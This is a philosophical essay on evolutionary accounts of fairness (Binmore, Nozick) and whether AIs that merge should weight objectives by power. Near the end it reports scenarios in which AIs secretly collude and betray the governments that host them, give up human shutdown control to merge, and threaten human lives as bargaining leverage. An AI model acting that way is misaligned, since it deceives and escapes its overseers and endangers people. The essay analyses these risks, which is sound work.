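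Matthew and Luke both prefer any way of taking turns to a breakdown in which both play. If they shared the evenings equally, each would average 7, compared with 0 for Luke and 3 for Matthew if both played. Luke therefore doesn't have to accept Braithwaite's one evening in four to give Matthew a reason to agree. A defence of that division has to show that it is fair for Matthew to profit from his tolerance of noise, and it is difficult to see why the bargaining power he gets from that tolerance should entitle him to more evenings.

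Rawls meant the veil of ignorance to keep out this kind of leverage, but Binmore's version lets it back in through the social indices. Ślepowroński reports the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash's (2009) objection that if people's comparisons adapt to inequality, this undermines the original reason for using the veil. In the Meeting Game, for example, Eve's gain falls from 24 to 20 as the indices drift. If she has absorbed the new indices, she will judge the result fair from behind the veil.

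Binmore has a good answer to the objection if he is only describing how people judge fairness, since people who live with inequality often do come to accept it. He also thinks that telling people how they ought to compare themselves with others only gets in the way of practical reform. But the objection succeeds against anyone who uses his version of the original position to justify a norm, because Eve's agreement can't show that the balance of power is fair if that balance produced her agreement.

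### Can free bargaining lead to injustice?

Threats are not the only way to arrive at an unequal norm, as the group-tag models show. This causes trouble for Robert Nozick's view that a distribution is just if it came about by just steps. O'Connor argues that the models push against this view. The argument has three premises:

1. The steps in the models appear to be just, since people make their demands freely and nobody forces them to bargain or to change what they ask for.
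2. The process often gives one group more than another for no reason except accident.
3. Such an outcome is unjust.

If all three are true, just steps can lead to injustice. O'Connor notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar worry in 1978. Arrow imagined that each member of a dominant group decided, for their own reasons, to trade with a minority only on terms very unfavourable to the minority, and asked whether we would call the results just.

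Nozick could deny that the steps are just, because blues demand more from greens than from each other. But he would find it hard to call this unjust if people are free to choose their own terms for dealing with others. The reply also fails where nobody discriminates. In the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues, players didn't know there were two groups, and the minority still came to ask for less. According to O'Connor, Mohseni and colleagues use this result to argue that a process can satisfy Nozick's principles at every stage and still end in a very unfair outcome.

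Another possible reply is that the demand game leaves out who originally owned the 10 units, which matters to Nozick. O'Connor acknowledges that Nozick isn't very specific about which processes count as just. His theory covers how people first acquire things and how they transfer them, and two people dividing a joint product aren't obviously doing either. This limits the argument, but it also leaves Nozick with little to say about a very common kind of bargain.

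Nozick's best reply is probably to accept the outcome. He thought that free choices would upset any preferred pattern of shares, so he wouldn't be surprised that they upset equality between groups. O'Connor's argument then depends on our conviction that it is unjust for one group to get less by accident. People who find this obvious have a good reason to reject a purely historical view. But this conviction is also a moral belief with an evolutionary history, so critics of Nozick can't rely on it here while using a general debunking argument elsewhere.

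### Should fairness stay small?

Although Binmore presents his theory as descriptive, he recommends that people use the original position for large social reforms, as they already do for small everyday problems. Ślepowroński argues that the descriptive theory, even if true, gives us reason to distrust this recommendation.

His first objection is that Binmore ignores his own repeated warning that it is misleading to generalise from small, close-knit groups to whole societies. Binmore explains odd behaviour in laboratory games by saying that people are using fairness outside the setting in which it evolved. A modern state is also very different from that setting. Most of Binmore's foragers eat what they find within a few days, whereas farming and industrial societies store goods and wait much longer for returns. If fairness appeals to us because it suited foragers, its appeal is poor evidence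 that it would work for a tax system.

This is also a debunking argument, but it concerns whether fairness is useful, not whether beliefs about it are true. It therefore doesn't depend on any view about moral truth, and we could test it by observing how well large institutions work when they follow people's ideas of fairness. We can't observe mind-independent moral facts in this way.

The second objection is that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating people, such as markets, hierarchies, reputation and law. Prices coordinate millions of strangers who never imagine themselves in one another's place, and rescue services rely on a chain of command. Ślepowroński points out that without that comparison, we can't know whether fairness is the best device for large societies or just the one Binmore chose to model.

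The demand for a comparison is reasonable, but the alternatives don't all solve the same problem. Prices determine what people get, given what they own, but not who should own what or how much tax they should pay. A chain of command can organise a rescue without settling who pays for it afterwards. Showing that another device coordinates people more efficiently doesn't show that they would, or should, accept the resulting shares. Ślepowroński himself recognises a trade-off between happiness from plenty and happiness from fairness, and says that Binmore's theory can't tell us how to make it.

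He stresses that he is sceptical about fairness on a large scale, not about morality as a whole. He proposes that local communities and professional associations use fairness to share benefits and settle disputes, while markets, courts and governments handle larger problems. He sees that local norms could turn into something like a caste system, so he wants higher authorities to guarantee basic rights and people's freedom to leave.

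This danger seems serious, because in the group-tag models a 7–3 norm can take hold in a community where everybody knows who belongs to which group. Its members may sincerely call the norm fair. Protection for the people it disadvantages would then have to come from rules that apply to everyone, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify overriding a local norm for their sake without appealing to some idea of fairness that holds on a large scale.

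## Do evolutionary accounts support weighting merged AI objectives by power?

People can keep objecting to an unfair norm, and enough objections may eventually change it. Two AI systems that merge may fix their terms permanently, so more depends on the initial terms. The best-known proposal weights each system's objectives by its power. Binmore's theory seems to support this proposal, because it implies that human fairness norms also come to follow power in the long run.

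### Where the idea comes from

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds the permanent problem of making managers serve the owners. Dai thought AIs could avoid that problem by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, checking its design during construction, and then handing over everything they own to it. Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one in this way.

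Dai left the parties to agree on the weights. In Scott Alexander's story about the paperclip and thumbtack systems, which LessWrong quotes, the weights depend on each side's strength or its chance of winning a war. Alexander published the story on 1 April, and Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* suggests the date provides plausible deniability. In the story, merging has advantages even over a treaty that gives each side half the universe. If some materials are better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks, the successor can use each material for the product it suits, and present a united front to any third party.

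Merged objectives need not be weighted by power. Oesterheld argues that agents in distant civilisations, who cooperate only because they reason alike, should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities. These agents can hardly threaten each other, so power has no obvious role in their bargain.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three fictional AIs avoid a war by dividing outer space according to their power. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. They then build a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce this division rather than to maximise a weighted sum of their objectives.

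### How power becomes a weight

If two parties would reach the Nash bargaining solution by bargaining directly, we can work out which merger weights would lead their successor to choose the same outcome.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Consider a tiny move along the frontier of efficient outcomes that raises party 1's utility by a and lowers party 2's by b. The product of the gains changes by about a × g₂ − b × g₁. At the Nash solution the product is as large as possible, so this change must be zero, and b/a = g₂/g₁. The successor's weighted sum changes by w₁ × a − w₂ × b. That must also be zero if the successor is to stay at the same outcome, so w₁/w₂ = b/a. Putting the two together gives

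w₁ : w₂ = 1/(u₁ − d₁) : 1/(u₂ − d₂)

Each party's merger weight is therefore inversely proportional to its gain, so the party with less to gain gets the larger weight. A party with a good fallback gains less from any given deal and so has less to lose from a breakdown, which makes it powerful.

Suppose the efficient outcomes are those where u₁² + u₂² = 1 and neither utility is negative. Either party can get 1 if the other gets nothing, or both can get about 0.71.

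| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Gains | Merger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 50%, 50% |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.84, 0.54 | 0.34, 0.54 | 61%, 39% |

The percentages depend on how we scale the utilities. If we double all of party 2's numbers, its preferences stay the same, but its gain doubles and its weight halves relative to party 1's. The weights in the second row become 76% and 24%, and the successor still chooses the same outcome. An instruction to "set the weights at 60–40" therefore has no definite meaning until the parties agree on a scale.

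The Nash solution itself doesn't depend on the scale. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) proves that it is the only scale-independent rule that satisfies an axiom based on separating the cooperative part of a bargain from the competitive part.

### When weights fail to produce a mix

In the demand game with d = (4, 0), the Nash solution is 7–3. Both players gain 3 units, so the formula gives them equal weights even though player 1 has much more power. But equal weights don't single out 7–3, because the utilities add up to 10 at every efficient division. With weights of 51–49, the successor gives all 10 units to player 1.

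Alexander's example has the same problem. Suppose that a given amount of any material can make the same number of paperclips or thumbtacks, and that each system wants as many as possible of its own product. A successor that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will then make only paperclips. To get a 60–40 mix, the parties would have to write that division into the successor's instructions, as the AIs do with Consensus-1. Weights work better when each party values each additional unit of resources less than the last, or when different materials suit different goals.

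The parties could also let a weighted coin decide which goal the successor pursues. They may both want this when neither would accept losing outright. But an AI that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so it would have no reason to toss the coin. Two months after the first message, Dai raised a more general version of this difficulty in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Dai claimed that two rational AIs may be unable to agree on a rational successor, yet able to agree on one that breaks the rules of standard decision theory.

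Fixed weights are also a problem when the parties hold different beliefs. In an example by Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

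An efficient robot therefore has to change its weights as it learns, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot observes. If Alice starts with 61% and Bob with 39%, seeing a green cake changes the weights to about 15% and 85%, and Bob gets the whole cake. Power can set the initial weights, but they then shift toward whoever predicts better, so merging by power would favour good forecasters over time, regardless of how powerful they were at the start.

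### Is the chance of winning a measure of power?

Suppose that both systems value resources in proportion to their amount, and that one has a 60% chance of winning a war. The Nash solution gives that system less than 60%, because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the systems would expect 48% and 32% from fighting. The Nash solution splits the remaining 20% equally, which gives 58% and 42%. If the war would destroy half of everything, the shares are 55% and 45%, and if it would destroy everything, they are equal. Alexander's reasons for avoiding war are also reasons for a more equal split than 60–40.

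Costs that fall mainly on one side matter even more. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out conflict, yet together they get three quarters of space. Elara-3 concedes this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a caring AI has a 70% chance of winning all the resources in a war and a ruthless AI has a 30% chance. The caring AI considers the deaths in a war as bad as losing half the resources. Its disagreement payoff is then 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the ruthless AI, so the Nash solution gives the caring AI only 45% of the resources. The ruthless AI is less likely to win, but it has more power in the sense used here because a breakdown in bargaining would be worse for the caring AI.

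### Does human fairness vindicate power weights?

The best argument that evolution vindicates a power-weighted merger builds on Binmore:

1. Human fairness norms help people settle on a balance of power, and in the long run they give the same answer as the Nash bargaining solution.
2. Fairness has no further standard that these norms could fail to meet.
3. A merger whose weights are proportional to 1/gain also gives the Nash bargaining solution.

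So such a merger is fair in the only sense there is. Binmore makes the first two premises sound like realism. In the lecture, he describes Justice with her blindfold, scales and sword, and says that without power behind her she would be only "a utopian fancy".

The third premise is true whenever weights can select the outcome, but it doesn't support every merger that people might call power-weighted. As the war example shows, weights or shares that match the odds of victory usually give a different outcome.

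The first premise is true at best in the long run. A norm can take generations to adjust to a change in power, and in the group-tag models it may not reflect power at all. In the laboratory, people tend to exploit strong positions less than bargaining formulas predict. The norms people regard as fair at any given time will therefore often differ from the Nash solution. When Adam's position improved in the Meeting Game, the old indices still protected Eve for a while. A merger based on current power would remove that protection, even though it is a normal part of human fairness on Binmore's own account.

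The second premise creates a different problem. If "fair" means whatever a shared norm requires, terms can be fair or unfair only where such a norm exists. Rival AIs that merge for the first time have no established practice of merging, so their terms would be neither. We could apply the norms of their human owners instead, but those also take account of need and effort, and usually favour equal shares between people in similar positions. The argument gives a good reason to predict that hard bargainers will agree on power weights, but it doesn't show that those weights are fair.

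### Does our tolerance of power count as evidence?

Some people may still find power weights acceptable. After all, shareholders in a company merger usually get stakes that reflect what each company is worth. The best debunking argument is aimed at this reaction:

1. People who live under terms that follow power tend to come to think those terms fair.
2. They would do so whether or not the terms were fair.
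3. Our readiness to accept a power-weighted merger is therefore no evidence that it is fair.

The first premise has some support. In the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, students' ideas of a fair division followed what their group had ended up doing. An AI's approval would add little support, since a model trained on human text may have picked up the same tolerance.

This argument is narrower than a general debunking of moral beliefs, but it can't show that equal weights would be fairer, because our liking for equality also has an evolutionary explanation. It does show that the parties' consent can't settle which weights are fair if past power has shaped what they will accept.

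A defender could reply that power weights don't need to feel fair, because both parties do better under them than in a war. The debunking argument doesn't undermine this reason, but the reason supports far too wide a range of weights. In the example with d = (0.5, 0), any weight for party 1 between about 37% and 100% leaves both parties at least as well off as they would be in a breakdown. Equal weights would give party 1 a utility of 0.71, well above its fallback of 0.5. Avoiding war is therefore a reason to merge, but choosing 61% over 50% requires some other reason.

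There is also a practical objection that doesn't depend on where our ideas of fairness came from: weighting by power gives each party a reason to build up its threats before it bargains. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) see trade between groups with different values as one of the more plausible routes to a very good future, but warn that extortion could cancel or reverse the gains. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that groups that carry out some of their threats may create the outcomes others most want to avoid. Alexander's AIs never need to carry out threats because both can predict the war, but AIs that misjudge each other's strength or resolve might have to.

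### What a merger lacks

Even if evolution did vindicate human norms, a merger differs from human bargaining in ways that matter to the explanation.

The evolutionary models depend on repeated bargaining. Skyrms's populations reach equal division over many meetings, and Young's bargainers approach the Nash solution through a long series of mistakes. If two AIs merge once, no such process selects their terms. A society of AIs that merged in stages would lose one bargainer with each merger, so a hundred AIs could make at most 99 pairwise mergers. Norms could still develop beforehand if the AIs traded with each other for a long time, but a norm about trades might not suit a merger.

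Mergers also leave less room for correction. Suppose party 1 loses its fallback of 0.5 the day after the merger. Two people who bargained repeatedly could renegotiate, and a group stuck with a bad norm could begin to refuse it. But the original AIs no longer exist as separate bargainers, so the successor keeps maximising with weights of 61% and 39%. The shifts in weight that Critch and Russell describe don't help, because they respond to the accuracy of the parties' forecasts, not to changes in their power or needs. The parties could write a right to renegotiate into the successor's design, but they would then lose much of the certainty that made merging attractive.

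Finally, the parties share no risk that they could insure against. Binmore's foragers share food because today's lucky hunter may be unlucky tomorrow. He similarly attributes the mildness of most punishments to the chance that the next person to break the rules will be oneself, a friend or a relative. A system with the objective of making paperclips will never find its objective changed to making thumbtacks, and once it has merged, it will never be the weaker party in a later bargain.

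Binmore warns about applying a sense of fairness outside its usual setting. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz watched an inexperienced young jackdaw go through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. Binmore says we can learn about the bird's instinct from this, as long as we don't suppose that the instinct is adapted to tables. Likewise, people's reactions to a merger between AIs may reveal something about human fairness without being a good guide to how AIs should merge.

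### If the merger is binding

If the successor works as designed, neither party to a merger can back out. In this respect a merger is more like a modern state than a band of foragers, because it resembles an agreement with outside enforcement. Binmore's theory gives the utilitarian rule instead of the egalitarian one under such enforcement, so it seems to recommend utilitarian terms for binding mergers. This is an inference, and Binmore makes no claim about merging AIs. But he does say that if we treat a government as an all-powerful but benign enforcer of what people decide under fair conditions, we have a reason for it to make utilitarian decisions.

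The utilitarian rule divides each party's gain by its social index, so a party's merger weight under this rule is 1 divided by its index. The table compares three rules for the example with d = (0.5, 0), using equal indices for Binmore's two rules. The last column shows the average for a party with an even chance of being the strong one.

| Rule | Strong party, weak party | Merger weights | Average of the two |
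|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.91, 0.41 | 69%, 31% | 0.66 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.84, 0.54 | 61%, 39% | 0.69 |
| Utilitarian | 0.71, 0.71 | 50%, 50% | 0.71 |

With equal indices, then, the fallback has no effect under binding enforcement unless a party prefers it to the utilitarian outcome, so power matters only as a veto. If party 1 had a fallback of 0.8, it would refuse 0.71, and the utilitarian choice among the outcomes it would accept is 0.8 for party 1 and 0.6 for party 2. Outside options worked the same way in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment, where they mattered only when a bargainer would use them.

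The weights depend on the indices, though. If the indices have already adapted to power in the way Binmore expects, they will be in the ratio of the gains at the Nash solution, 0.34 to 0.54, and the utilitarian rule will again give weights of 61% and 39%. But that adaptation takes a long history of people imitating one another. AIs that have only just met have no such history, so the theory doesn't determine their indices or their weights.

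A more serious weakness in the inference is that the parties to a merger usually know which of them is stronger when they sign. In Binmore's theory, the outside party enforces a deal that people would make without knowing who they will turn out to be, whereas a merger enforces the deal the parties actually sign. Nothing binds the stronger party before it signs, so it can refuse to bargain as if it didn't know its position. In the example, it has reason to refuse because it would rather have 0.84 than 0.71.

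The inference works better for agreements that the parties make early. Suppose two developers expect their AIs to merge eventually, but each thinks its own AI is as likely as the other's to be the one with a fallback of 0.5. As the last column shows, both expect slightly more from equal weights than from waiting and bargaining by power. Their uncertainty is real, much like the foragers' about tomorrow's hunt. They would need to bind themselves before it ends, since whichever developer came out ahead would want to reopen the deal.

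Enforcement might also fail. The AIs that design Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that they have built their agreement into its goals, because controlling an AI's goals is difficult even for them. Binmore's case for utilitarian government likewise fails if officials have interests of their own. If Consensus-1 might depart from its instructions, the parties can't treat the merger as fully binding, so they have more reason to choose terms that each would still accept later.

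### Do people left out of the bargain count?

The weighted sum gives everyone outside the merger a weight of zero, so the successor would sacrifice any amount of their welfare for the smallest gain to one of the merging parties, unless one of those parties cared about them. The Nash solution also excludes outsiders, because it multiplies only the parties' gains.

Human norms can also exclude people, such as those who can't contribute. But insiders often have reasons to take outsiders into account. Outsiders may be useful to someone or able to cause trouble, and the insiders' own children may one day be in their place. Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could similarly be safe among far more capable robots if the robots keep peace with us through the same laws they use among themselves, because they would then have reason to respect our property.

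*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that merging would undermine this hope. AIs that have combined their utilities need no laws to keep peace with each other, so humans could not rely on such laws for protection. The post also notes that an AI which lets humans shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging makes AIs more competitive, developers will be under pressure to give up that control, and if some humans keep it, their AIs may be excluded from the bargain.

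In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their agreement on space secret from the governments that hosted them. Leaders sign what they think is a narrow arms-control treaty, and the AIs they relied on get three quarters of the universe for their own purposes. Chinese leaders are among those who realise too late that their AI has betrayed them. These governments had armies and data centres, but they couldn't use that power to get a share because they didn't know what the AIs were bargaining over.

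When merged objectives are weighted by power, people with no weight of their own can still affect the outcome through the utility of a party that cares about them. This gives them some protection, but it also makes them useful as hostages, because a threat against them lowers the disagreement payoff of the party that wants to protect them. For example, Elara-3 cares about human deaths, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 improve their terms by preparing weapons that could kill humans.
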